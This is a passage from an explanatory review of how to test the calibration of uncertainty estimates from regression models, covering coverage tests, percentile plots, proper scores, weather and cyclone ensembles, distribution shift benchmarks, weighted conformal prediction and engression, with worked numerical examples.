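Counting how many outcomes fall inside an interval limits the influence of outliers, because each miss counts once, however large it is. In *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024), Pernot uses the interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction. It contains 95 percent of outcomes if the errors are Gaussian, and within half a percentage point of that if they follow a Student-t distribution with the same variance and more than three degrees of freedom. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know which of these distributions the errors follow.

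This made 23 of the 33 materials datasets testable, compared with 17 for squared standardized errors. Eighteen of the 23 passed. In the other five, the prediction intervals contained slightly too many outcomes, but never more than 97 percent. When Pernot divided each of the 18 passing datasets into 20 groups by stated uncertainty, most groups also passed, and the worst dataset failed in four of its groups.

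The test is robust because coverage at the 95 percent level hardly depends on the shape of the distribution, but for the same reason a pass gives little information about other levels. Pernot also counted outcomes within one standard deviation, where a Gaussian has about two thirds, and found too many in all 33 datasets. Heavy-tailed errors produce this pattern because many are small, a few are very large, and fewer than expected fall in between. A user who needs 67 percent intervals therefore could not rely on the 95 percent result.

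### Percentile plots

A percentile plot checks calibration at all percentiles together. For each held-out case, the analyst finds the percentile of the predictive distribution at which the outcome fell. If the forecast is calibrated, 10 percent of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, 50 percent below the 50th, and so on. A plot of actual against stated shares then follows the diagonal. Weather forecasters use a related chart, the rank histogram, which groups cases by how many ensemble members lie below the outcome. Too many outcomes below or above all the members suggest overconfidence or bias.

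Percentile plots can reveal a wrongly shaped distribution that variance checks miss. In the earlier storm day example, there is a 10 percent chance of 100 mm of rain and otherwise none. A Gaussian with the correct mean of 10 and variance of 900 passes every comparison of variances. But a percentile plot clearly shows that its shape is wrong, because 90 percent of the outcomes fall at the 37th percentile and the rest near the 100th.

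Percentile plots can also mislead because they average over cases. Levi and colleagues showed this with 50,000 cases whose noise depended on the input. They gave each case a random standard deviation between 1 and 10, unrelated to its real noise, then applied a standard method that corrects the stated percentiles using separate data. The plot became almost perfect, although the stated uncertainties were still random. They also give an exact mathematical example in which a randomly chosen spread passes at every percentile.

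### Grouping by input features

The constant forecast of 5 passes all the variance-only checks so far, and a suitable mixture of the quiet and noisy distributions would pass the percentile plot too. The analyst can expose either one only by grouping cases by something other than the prediction. For the eight flats, a constant variance of 400 matches the average squared error. But when the flats are grouped by floor area, the actual variance is 80 for the smaller flats and 720 for the larger ones, so the ratio of predicted to actual standard deviation is 2.24 for the smaller flats and 0.75 for the larger ones.

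Pernot uses "consistency" to mean that predicted and unexplained variance agree within groups of similar predicted uncertainty, and "adaptivity" to mean that they agree within groups of similar inputs. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse measurements, suggests grouping by signal quality. This could show whether a monitor's error estimates hold for both noisy and clean recordings.

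If an analyst tests enough groups, some will fail by chance, so the analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results and base the choice on the intended use. The groups must also depend only on facts known at the time of the prediction, because grouping by the outcome can make a perfect forecast appear to fail.

### Proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness

Proper scoring rules assess calibration and sharpness in one number. Their expected value has one part for miscalibration and another for the scatter that remains among cases with the same forecast. The second part rewards sharpness, which means making forecasts as narrow as the available information allows. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends this decomposition from classification to more general predictions.

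A better proper score doesn't prove better calibration, as an example with the Brier score (lower is better) shows. Suppose the chance of rain is 10 percent on half of all days and 50 percent on the others. A forecaster who says 30 percent every day is calibrated and has an expected score of 0.21. One who gives the correct 10 and 50 percent scores 0.17. A third, who says 0 and 60 percent, is miscalibrated on every day but scores 0.18, better than the calibrated forecaster who always says 30.

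The next table shows the measures for the cases with true variances of 1 and 9. The forecasts are Gaussian with correct means, and the log-likelihood omits the constant term.

| Predicted variances | Spread-skill ratio | Average squared standardized error | ENCE | Negative log-likelihood | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.05 | 1.128 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.30 | 1.208 |
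| 9 and 1 | 1.00 | 4.56 | 133% | 2.83 | 1.395 |
| 0.6 and 27 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 36% | 1.20 | 1.214 |

Only the two proper scores, the log-likelihood and the CRPS, rank the correct forecast above all the others. Of the imperfect forecasts in the second and fourth rows, the fourth, which predicts more variance for noisier cases, has the better log-likelihood, but the second, which predicts constant variance, has a slightly better CRPS. Neither score shows what is wrong with a forecast, so the diagnostic checks are still needed.

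### Comparing the measures themselves

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, using ensembles of five mean-variance networks. On the real data, the measures formed two main clusters. The log-likelihood, the CRPS and other scores that improve with accuracy ranked the datasets similarly. Measures based on percentiles, coverage or groups mostly gave rankings similar to one another's, but these were sometimes the reverse of the first cluster's. On forest-fire data, the ensemble scored well on the first cluster and worst on the second. Some conflict is expected because a forecast can be accurate even when its variances are badly calibrated.

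For a clearer test, Wibbeke and colleagues created calibrated predictions and then introduced known errors. When they reduced all standard deviations by 10 percent, most proper scores did not worsen by at least 3 percent, the threshold for counting a change. They take this as a sign that these scores are insensitive to changes in variance alone.

The threshold explains much of that result. A proper score changes very little close to its minimum, so a small difference in CRPS can correspond to a noticeable error in the stated spread. For a Gaussian, reducing the standard deviation by 10 percent raises the expected CRPS by only 0.3 percent, while the ENCE rises from 0 to 11 percent. With enough test cases, the change in CRPS would still be detectable.

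Wibbeke and colleagues also damaged the predictions in a second way, multiplying every predicted mean by 0.9, and most proper scores improved. The predictions may have become more accurate, because each one had been made by adding noise to the true outcome, and shrinking such a prediction can reduce its error. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the squared outcomes average 10, multiplying by 0.9 lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91.

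In the most complex test, which distorted means and standard deviations by different amounts across cases, the ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) were the most dependable. The CWC is the average interval width, multiplied by a penalty if coverage falls below its target. With the settings used, the CWC doubles as soon as coverage drops below 95 percent, which can easily happen by chance even with a perfect forecast. At 90 percent coverage, it is about 13 times the average width.

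Wibbeke and colleagues recommend using the ENCE with at least 500 to 1,000 test cases, or about 100 per group. This only partly conflicts with Pernot's criticism. They used the ENCE to compare two versions of the same predictions, with the same number of cases and groups, while Pernot mainly objects to treating a single ENCE value as proof that a forecast is calibrated.

### Spread and error in weather ensembles

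Weather forecasting provides the largest test of whether spread matches error. Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast and found that FGN's spread-skill ratio was close to 1 at all lead times up to 15 days. GenCast was also well calibrated, but slightly less so over the first five to seven days. The test used a version of GenCast adjusted for operational weather data, which was slightly less well calibrated than the original.

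FGN's 6.5 percent lead in CRPS comes mostly from greater accuracy, rather than from the small difference in calibration. Its ensemble mean had a 5.8 percent lower root mean squared error on average. If two forecasts have the same shape and their spreads match their errors, CRPS falls in proportion to the error, so this reduction would lower CRPS by about 5.8 percent.

FGN's 56 forecasts come from four networks and aren't fully independent draws, so Alet and colleagues use uncorrected versions of CRPS and root mean squared error. With 56 forecasts, the standard correction changes the spread-skill ratio by less than 1 percent, so it hardly affects the conclusion.

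A good ratio doesn't guarantee good coverage. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) checked temperature and precipitation forecasts for 2022 to 2024 from GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, which belongs to the CRPS-trained AIFS family. They counted how often the weather fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each ensemble, which should happen 90 percent of the time. Coverage was usually too low, and it varied by region. For GenCast's five-day temperature forecasts, coverage was better over the ocean than over land, and it especially needed improvement in the Andes and India. NeuralGCM's coverage was better over land than over the ocean.

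Ensemble size may explain part of the shortfall. AIFS-ENS had only 25 members, and Asch and colleagues estimated percentiles by interpolating between members. Under the usual convention, where the lowest and highest members are the 0th and 100th percentiles, a perfect ensemble would cover only about 83 percent of outcomes with 25 members and about 87 percent with 56. Ensemble size can't explain the regional differences within one model.

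Coverage was even lower for extremes, which Asch and colleagues define as outcomes above the 95th percentile of past weather for the place and date. Some loss of coverage is inevitable here for any uncertain forecast, because the cases are selected by their outcomes. For example, a forecast that always gives the historical distribution is calibrated, but its central 90 percent interval contains none of the outcomes above the 95th percentile. We therefore can't tell from the figures alone how much of the loss is due to faults in the models.

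Asch and colleagues then adjusted the intervals continually, widening them after misses and narrowing them after successes. Average coverage reached its target almost exactly, but the CRPS hardly changed. This again shows that the CRPS may change little after a correction that matters to someone who uses the intervals.

### How the four views fare

Mean-variance networks often predict too little variance on held-out data. The object detector's standard deviations had to be multiplied by only 1.1 to 1.2, compared with about eight for some of the chemistry networks described earlier. After rescaling, such a network's predicted variance can match the unexplained variance well within groups, but it doesn't separately account for errors in the predicted mean.

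Treating a network's weights as random is meant to account for uncertainty that point predictions leave out, but developers often still use held-out errors to set the size of the predicted variance. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Bayesian variance formulas that multiply two parts. The first measures how unusual the new input is compared with the training inputs, and hardly depends on the training outcomes. The second is a constant that developers have to calibrate on validation data. Such a method can rank cases well by uncertainty and still need rescaling before its variance matches the errors.

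With only five networks, the formula given earlier for a deep ensemble's total variance understates the part from disagreement. For the 200 m² flat, it gave 900 for noise and 800 for disagreement, a total of 1,700. If the true mean resembles one more draw from the same distribution as the five network means, the expected squared error of the ensemble's mean is 800 × 6/4 = 1,200, and the total should be 2,100. For the familiar 120 m² flat, the same correction raises the total only from 770 to 795, so the problem would hardly show in an average over mostly familiar cases.

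The strongest spread-skill result comes from FGN, which uses noise-fed networks. But that result is for an ensemble, so it doesn't show that a single noise-fed network's spread would match its errors as well. The mostly good percentile results on the UCI datasets also came from pooled samples.

Variances estimated from held-out errors are almost certain to match the unexplained variance on average if new cases resemble the held-out ones, so a match is not much of an achievement. A single variance for all inputs has the same weakness as the constant forecast of 5. An input-dependent estimate, such as a variance head, can avoid this weakness, but it should be judged only by how much it improves on the constant variance.

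### Where the tests leave a disagreement

Researchers favor different tests partly because they have different aims. Those who train on a proper score judge the full distribution by such scores. Users of conformal methods want intervals to achieve their stated coverage, and Asch and colleagues call coverage "the ultimate measure of calibration". Levi and colleagues want the mean squared error to match the predicted variance at each value of that variance. Supporters of random weights can reply that ordinary held-out cases resemble the training data, so model uncertainty is small there and has little effect on these tests. A match in total variance also doesn't show how much of the variance comes from noise and how much from the model's ignorance.

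A fair comparison would give every method the same training data, a similar network and a similar amount of computation. The analyst would then rescale each method's variances on the same held-out set and test all the methods on a third set. Without the common rescaling, the comparison partly measures which developers tuned the level of the variance. The study of variance heads by Jordahn and colleagues did this for the first and fourth views. Extending it to dropout, deep ensembles and noise-fed networks would allow a fair comparison of all four.

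The test set would have to be large. Distinguishing a spread-skill ratio of 0.95 from 1 by two standard errors takes about 800 cases if the errors are Gaussian, and about 2,000 if they follow a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom. Each group of inputs that the analyst wants to check needs that many cases. Synthetic data with known conditional variances would also allow a direct check for each input, which isn't possible with real data.

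The comparison should include a constant-variance baseline and report the accuracy of the means separately. If dropout or an ensemble with equally accurate means still had better proper scores after rescaling, and its predicted variance still matched the unexplained variance better within input groups, random weights would be adding information that a variance head does not capture. If the advantage disappeared, the earlier gains would have come from the overall scale of the variance, which any of the methods can learn from held-out errors.

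## Do the estimates hold where data are thin or conditions change?

Even a large and fair test on held-out data covers only inputs like those in the test set. If predicted variance matches unexplained variance in such a test, it does so on average, with each kind of input weighted by how often it occurs in the test set. The match can fail on new data that contain the same kinds of input in different proportions.

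In the earlier example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half, and an interval that extends 3.85 on either side of the prediction covers 90 percent of outcomes. If nine in ten new cases come from the noisier group, the same interval covers only 82 percent, although the network's means are still correct. Coverage measured on a held-out set gives no information about kinds of input that the set doesn't contain, such as a 200 m² flat when all the test flats have 80 or 120 m².

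Held-out data can also differ from new cases in ways that are easy to miss. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, show this by predicting how many flights simulated aircraft engines have left before they fail. When they held out whole engines to set the width of 95 percent conformal intervals, the intervals covered 96 percent of outcomes for new engines. When they held out random rows from engines that also appeared in training, coverage for new engines fell to 90 percent. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage fell from 90 to 78 percent. The model had partly learned the individual engines, so its errors on the held-out rows were smaller than its errors on new engines.

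A match between predictions and held-out data is also better evidence about groups than about single cases. Suppose a model receives the floor area and the state of the kitchen but ignores the kitchen. For every 80 m² flat it predicts a mean price of 200 and a variance of 80, and held-out sales confirm both figures. But no individual flat has that distribution, because flats with original kitchens have a mean of 192 and those with new kitchens a mean of 208, each with a variance of 16. An analyst who thinks to split the group by kitchen can find the error. Even with further splitting, though, the analyst can't check the predicted spread for one flat, because a single sale gives only one price.

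### A gap in the training data

Researchers who generate their own data know the true curve everywhere, so they can compare methods where training points are missing. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik used a sine wave plus a random parabola as the true curve, with inputs from −1.3 to 1.3. They left out all training points between −0.5 and 0.5 and trained on 15, 50 or 150 points from the rest of the range.

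One study compared Monte Carlo dropout with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights were sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions. Under this prior, outcomes at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, and the correlation falls almost to zero as the inputs move apart, so each training point reduces uncertainty mainly nearby.

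The intervals from the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had about the same width everywhere. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened them by a similar amount across the whole range. In a second test, with two inputs and a hole in the data, the dropout variance stayed constant across the hole even though the errors inside it were large.

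One possible reason is that the variance formula for a single linear unit, w²x²r/(1 − r), includes the input x but not its distance from the nearest training point. In the experiment, the missing inputs lie around zero, where the formula gives the smallest variance. A network with hidden layers doesn't follow the formula exactly, but Djupskås and colleagues sometimes found less dropout uncertainty away from the data than near it.

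Pooling networks from different random starts helped because the networks differed more in the gap than near the data, which widened the pooled interval where it should be wider. The interval's shape came even closer to that of the Bayesian methods when the pooled networks ran without dropout, so the improvement came from training several networks, as in a deep ensemble.

The experiment was small, and the networks in its one-input tests had two hidden layers of 32 units. The dropout rate stayed at 0.15 regardless of the number of data points, so the results don't apply directly to methods that learn the rate. The dropout and Bayesian networks also used different activation functions. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method. A wider interval isn't necessarily correct either, since the width of a Gaussian process's interval in a gap in the data depends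 on its prior.

### Why no loss on single outcomes can teach model uncertainty

A more direct approach is to train a network to output its model uncertainty. In 2020 Amini and colleagues proposed a regression network whose four outputs define a distribution over Gaussians. If this distribution is concentrated on similar Gaussians, the network outputs low model uncertainty.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no meaningful loss can make such a network state its model uncertainty faithfully, in regression or in classification. A short calculation from their definition of the expected loss shows the obstacle. Let Q be the justified belief about the true distribution and R the belief that the network states. In expectation, nature first draws a distribution p from Q and then an outcome y from p, so

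expected loss = E_{p from Q} E_{y from p} [L(R, y)] = E_{y from p̄} [L(R, y)]

where p̄ is the average of all the distributions in Q. The loss depends on Q only through this average, and many different beliefs have the same average.

For the larger flats, for example, one belief is that prices vary around a known mean of 280 with a variance of 900. Another is that they vary with a variance of 720 around an uncertain mean, which itself has a variance of 180. Both beliefs imply the same Gaussian for the next price, with a variance of 900, so any statement R has the same expected loss under both. If stating "900 and no doubt about the mean" gives the lowest expected loss when the mean is known, it also does so when the mean is uncertain.

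In the network by Amini and colleagues, for example, the main part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Student-t distribution. That distribution has only three parameters, while the network has four outputs, so the outcomes can't determine how the network should divide its uncertainty between noise and model. A penalty term sets this division, and developers choose its strength. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), an earlier analysis of classification, found that losses of this type favor too much or too little stated confidence, and that the stated uncertainty doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

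The argument concerns networks that learn their model uncertainty by minimizing a loss on single outcomes. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate it differently, so they avoid the obstacle, but the size of their estimates depends on the choice of prior or training procedure.

### Two measurements for each input

The obstacle also disappears if the training data include two independent outcomes for every input. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) use such data in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extending a method that Johnson and colleagues had developed for classification. Laboratories that repeat their experiments often have data of this kind.

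The network learns to predict the first outcome from x, and the second outcome from x and the first outcome. The loss is the sum of the two negative log-likelihoods. A user doesn't need measured outcomes for a new input, because the program draws a value from the network's first prediction and feeds it back as if it were a measurement. The program then checks whether the second prediction differs from the first. If the network had the true distribution for this input, an independent measurement would add no information and the two predictions would be the same. A difference means the network is treating different kinds of input as one.

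Return to the model that ignores the kitchen, and suppose that its training data contain two independent sales for each kind of flat. A first price of 188 or 196 occurs only with an original kitchen, so the expected second price is 192. After a first price of 204 or 212, it is 208. The covariance of the two prices is

average of (first price × expected second price) − 200² = 40,064 − 40,000 = 64

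This 64 is exactly the variance of the two kitchen means around 200, which is the part of the predicted variance of 80 that comes from ignoring the kitchen. The other 16 is data noise. Foglia and colleagues prove that this split is correct for any model calibrated on pairs.

With one measurement per input, the only way to form a pair is to enter the same price twice. The model then learns that the second price always equals the first, so the covariance equals the total variance, which is the average squared price minus 200², or 80. The covariance would also be 80 if the kitchen made no difference and prices varied that much anyway, so the calculation can't separate the two cases.

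The method measures only one part of model uncertainty, the error from inputs that the model fails to distinguish. It relies on calibration, which nobody can check in a region without data. It also requires the two measurements to be independent once the inputs are known. If a badly mounted sensor shifts both by the same unrecorded amount, the covariance includes that shift, and the sensor fault looks like a failure of the model to distinguish inputs.

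### Coverage under real shifts

Most tests of how methods behave when conditions change had used classifiers, so in 2023 there was little evidence about regression. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, assembled eight image datasets to test regression methods. They adjusted each method's 90 percent intervals on held-out images from the training conditions, then measured coverage on images from different conditions.

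When the training and test sets of synthetic microscope images came from the same distribution, the prediction intervals from all five standard methods contained close to 90 percent of the true values. The methods were conformal prediction, quantile regression, a mean-variance network and two kinds of ensemble. When the training images contained 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, coverage for the ensemble of mean-variance networks was about 59 percent. Coverage fell step by step as the difference between the training and test ranges grew.

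None of the five methods reached 90 percent coverage on any of the six real-world datasets. The shortfall was small for satellite images from other African countries, where coverage was between 82 and 89 percent. Coverage was lower, at 60 to 80 percent, for heart volumes, where networks trained on images of contracted hearts were tested on images of filled ones. For tissue images from other institutions, most methods had coverage between 55 and 70 percent. Gustafsson and colleagues also let some methods decline to predict for unusual images. The best of these did better than the others but were still overconfident in many cases.

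In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues extended this work to more methods and to measured degrees of shift. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, tuning each method using only data from the training conditions. Under a soft shift, the new cases fall mostly towards one end of the range of a variable such as air temperature, but still overlap with the training cases. Under a hard shift, five datasets require predictions beyond the training range, such as for concrete older than 28 days or weather hotter than any in the training data. The other two involve a new type of engine fault and a pollution sensor's first winter. The table shows average coverage for ten of the methods, against a target of 95%.

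| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Interval width under hard shift (share of outcome range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian from decision trees (likelihood) | 88 | 81 | 72 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Deep ensemble (likelihood) | 96 | 91 | 81 | 60 | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96 | 93 | 85 | 65 | 0.31 |
| Bayesian network | 96 | 90 | 81 | 54 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 79 | 70 | 0.56 |
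| Quantile network | 90 | 85 | 77 | 46 | 0.27 |
| Fixed-width conformal | 96 | 89 | 79 | 48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalized quantiles | 96 | 91 | 83 | 56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96 | 94 | 90 | 75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformalized quantiles | 96 | 95 | 91 | 88, for the few cases with a finite interval | 0.36 |

Under soft shift, average coverage falls only slightly, but coverage in the worst subgroup is mostly 5 to 10 points below the average. Chance explains part of this gap, because the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. On three datasets, though, the subgroups are ranges of the shifting variable, and coverage is lowest in the range furthest from the training data.

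Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval captured the true value between 40 and 75 percent of the time on average, and a statistical test showed no systematic difference in interval quality. With only seven datasets, that test could easily miss a real difference. Dropout's slight lead over the deep ensemble is therefore not strong evidence against the gap experiment's result. The dropout networks here also had a tuned rate and a variance output. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Average coverage was 46 percent for predictions beyond the training range and 81 percent for the new fault and the winter sensor.

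Neither benchmark includes a noise-fed network, so there are no comparable coverage figures for the third view.

### Why the intervals miss

Accurate mean predictions don't guarantee reliable intervals. Under hard shift, the intervals from the three methods with the smallest point errors covered only 40 to 55 percent of outcomes. Across methods and datasets, coverage tended to fall most where point errors grew most, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The intervals generally didn't widen enough to match the larger errors, which Lawal and colleagues attribute to different causes in different models.

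Decision trees give the same prediction for every input beyond the last value at which they split. In data on the heating of buildings, window area was at most 25 percent of floor area in the training cases and 40 percent in the new ones. The conformalized tree model kept predicting 22.8 kWh/m², its prediction for 25 percent, while the actual average was 25.4. Conformal intervals around such predictions covered only 3 or 4 percent of outcomes, because their width, set from held-out errors, suited the old buildings but their centers were now too low. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5.

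The width of a Gaussian process's prediction intervals depends on the kernel, the function that determines how quickly correlation fades with distance. On ship engine data, one kernel covered every outcome under hard shift, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. The kernels chosen on validation data covered 80 percent of outcomes. On the heating data, choosing the kernel this way raised coverage from 8 to 48 percent. Validation data from the old conditions can't show which kernel suits the new ones. Improvements from tuning carried over to test data without a shift and under soft shift, but under hard shift the correlation between improvements on validation and test data was only 0.04.

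The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they contained only 60 percent of the true values. Multiplying all the widths by a single factor might correct the coverage. That factor would have to be estimated from errors made under the new conditions. Whether a factor estimated from old data would work has not been tested.

Coverage can fall with little warning, as it did for the pollution sensor. On held-out hours before December, coverage was 93 to 97 percent. From December to March, monthly coverage was 86 to 93 percent for conformalized quantiles, 77 to 84 percent for the deep ensemble and 69 to 74 percent for the Gaussian process. The drop came abruptly with the change of season, so checks in the preceding months would not have revealed a problem.

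### Reweighting the held-out errors

If developers have the new inputs but not yet the outcomes, they can give more weight to held-out errors from inputs that resemble the new ones. In the example with two noise levels, suppose again that the noisy group grows from half of all cases to nine in ten. Its errors get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the quiet group's errors get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With these weights, the interval extends 4.78 on either side of the prediction instead of 3.85, which restores 90 percent coverage.

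Weighted conformal prediction also counts the new case as an error of unknown size. With 99 held-out errors of weight 1 and a new case of weight 10, the known errors make up 99/109, or 91 percent, of the total weight. That isn't enough for a 95 percent interval, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. Lawal and colleagues count an infinitely wide interval as declining to answer.

Under soft shift the method kept its coverage, but it gave no interval for an average of 26 percent of cases across the six datasets where the exact weights were known. That share was no lower with the exact weights (28 percent) than with estimated ones, because the cause was the small number of relevant held-out cases. Under hard shift the method gave no interval for 85 percent of cases, and the intervals it did give weren't always reliable. On the concrete dataset, for example, it gave intervals for only about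 3 percent of cases, and those intervals covered 67 percent of outcomes.

Reweighting also assumes that outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way. Winter conditions and ageing changed how the pollution sensor responded, and reweighting inputs can't correct for that. Under those conditions, the method still covered 95 percent of the cases where it gave a prediction, but that coverage wasn't guaranteed.

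### Extrapolating from noise that enters first

None of these methods uses the scatter of the training outcomes to learn about inputs beyond the training range. Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's noise-fed method, can do so if the noise in the data is added to the input before the function is applied, y = g(x + η). The usual assumption is that noise is added to the function's output, y = g(x) + η.

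Suppose price depends on the true floor area through a function g, and the advertised area x is wrong by up to 20 m² in either direction. The largest advertised area in the training data is 120 m². Some flats advertised at 120 m² really have 140 m², so their prices contain information about g at 140. If the noise were instead added to the output of g, no training price would depend on g beyond 120.

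Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression then recovers g up to 140 m², which is the edge of the data plus the largest noise value, so more noise extends the range. The proof assumes unlimited data, a smooth, nonlinear function that always rises or always falls, symmetric noise, and a network that can represent the true model.

The result supports predictions of the median over a wider range of areas than predictions of spread. With symmetric noise, the median price at advertised area x is g(x), which is known for x up to 140 m². If all noise values between −20 and 20 are equally likely, the 90th percentile is g(x + 16), which is known only for x up to 124 m². The full distribution depends on g as far as x + 20, so part of it is undetermined when x is above 120 m².

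In a test on air pollution data, Shen and Meinshausen trained models to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond that range, while networks of the same design trained on squared error gave very different predictions from run to run. This result doesn't show whether the spread of engression's predicted distributions was right.

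If the noise is added to the function's output, the training data don't determine the curve outside their range. Shen and Meinshausen analyze the case y = x + x² plus noise, observed only at x = 1 and x = 2. As the amount of data grows, engression approaches the straight line 4x − 2 through the two averages. At x = 4 the line gives 14, while the true value is 20. They consider this a useful fallback, because least squares can't choose among the infinitely many parabolas through two points. But a straight line scales noise equally everywhere, so the predicted spread stays the same while the error grows. Repeated runs also approach the same line, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

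Data within the training range can partly test the assumption that noise is added to the input before the function is applied. If it is, outcomes should scatter more where the curve is steeper, so constant scatter around a bending curve is evidence against the assumption.

In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) apply the same idea to combinations, such as predicting the effect of two drugs together from data on each drug alone. Their theory again assumes that noise enters before a nonlinear function and that the outcome always rises or always falls with the noise. They note that neither their neural network nor the original engression software explicitly enforces all the assumptions, so the theorems don't automatically apply to a trained network.

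### Cyclone forecasts in use

Weather forecasting tests a model on new conditions every year. WeatherNext Cyclones, published in August 2026, uses the same noise-fed design as FGN. Alet, Andersson and colleagues trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms (*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026). For each test year, they retrained it on data up to the end of the previous year, so all the test storms were new. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center received its forecasts during the 2025 season and have begun to use them in their official work.

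The table shows accuracy and the reliability of the spread separately. The main comparison is with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

| Forecast | Accuracy or overall skill | Reliability of the stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Storm track | Average error of 230 km at five days, against 370 km for ECMWF and 335 km for GenCast | Spread-skill ratio close to 1 at most lead times |
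| Maximum wind speed | CRPS more than 50 percent lower than ECMWF and GenCast at many lead times | Spread slightly too small, but closer to the errors than in the other two ensembles |
| Strong winds at a given place | More useful for decisions than ECMWF at every wind threshold | Generally good, slightly overconfident at the higher thresholds |
| Rapid strengthening within 24 hours | Hits as a share of hits, misses and false alarms rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5 | Stated probabilities generally close to the observed frequencies |

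The track results show why accuracy and reliability need separate columns. ECMWF's track errors are much larger than the new model's, but its spread is about as reliable because each ensemble's spread roughly matches its own errors. The wind-speed score is harder to interpret because CRPS improves with both accuracy and calibration.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model helped the hurricane center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica in 2025. But one storm can't show whether the stated probabilities were right. The system now computes 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone instead of 50. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that none of them includes a 1-in-1,000 outcome falls from 95 to 37 percent. Alet and colleagues found that the larger ensemble was especially useful when protection costs little compared with the possible damage,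 so that even a small probability justifies acting. Extra scenarios describe the model's distribution more precisely, but they don't correct it if it is too narrow for very strong winds.

Alet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events. The results support this for strong storms of kinds found in the training records. But because the scores pool many storms, they don't show how reliable the spread is for a storm stronger than any in those records.

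A fair test would collect every forecast that gave about a 1 percent chance of a record and count how often a record followed. Testing only the storms that broke records wouldn't be fair, because it would select cases by their outcome. It takes about 800 independent forecasts to distinguish a true frequency of 2 percent from the stated 1 percent, and the many forecasts for a single storm aren't independent.

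### What to trust under which conditions

| Condition | What can be trusted | Evidence that would settle the open cases |
|---|---|---|
| New cases resemble the held-out cases | Average coverage, and the match between predicted and unexplained variance in groups that someone has tested | Larger tests within the groups that matter to users |
| Same kinds of input in different proportions | Reweighted held-out errors, if enough of them are relevant | Outcomes from the new mix, checked by subgroup |
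| A gap in the data, or inputs beyond their range | Often the ranking of cases by ensemble disagreement, but not the size of the stated uncertainty | Some outcomes from the new region, to see whether one correction factor works for the rest of it |
| A changed relation between inputs and outcomes, such as an ageing sensor | No coverage figure from before the change | Recent outcomes, collected continually |
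| Engression beyond the training range | The median up to a limit set by the noise, if the noise enters first and the function always rises or always falls | Outcomes just beyond the range, and a check that scatter follows the slope of the curve |
| Separating data noise from model error | The split from independent pairs, where the model is calibrated on pairs | Repeated measurements at the same inputs, including unusual ones |
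| Cyclone tracks in a new season | The spread at most lead times, as well as the mean | Yearly checks on storms that occurred after training |
| Record-breaking storms | Neither the stated probabilities nor the spread, until someone tests them | The frequency of records among all forecasts that gave them a similar probability |
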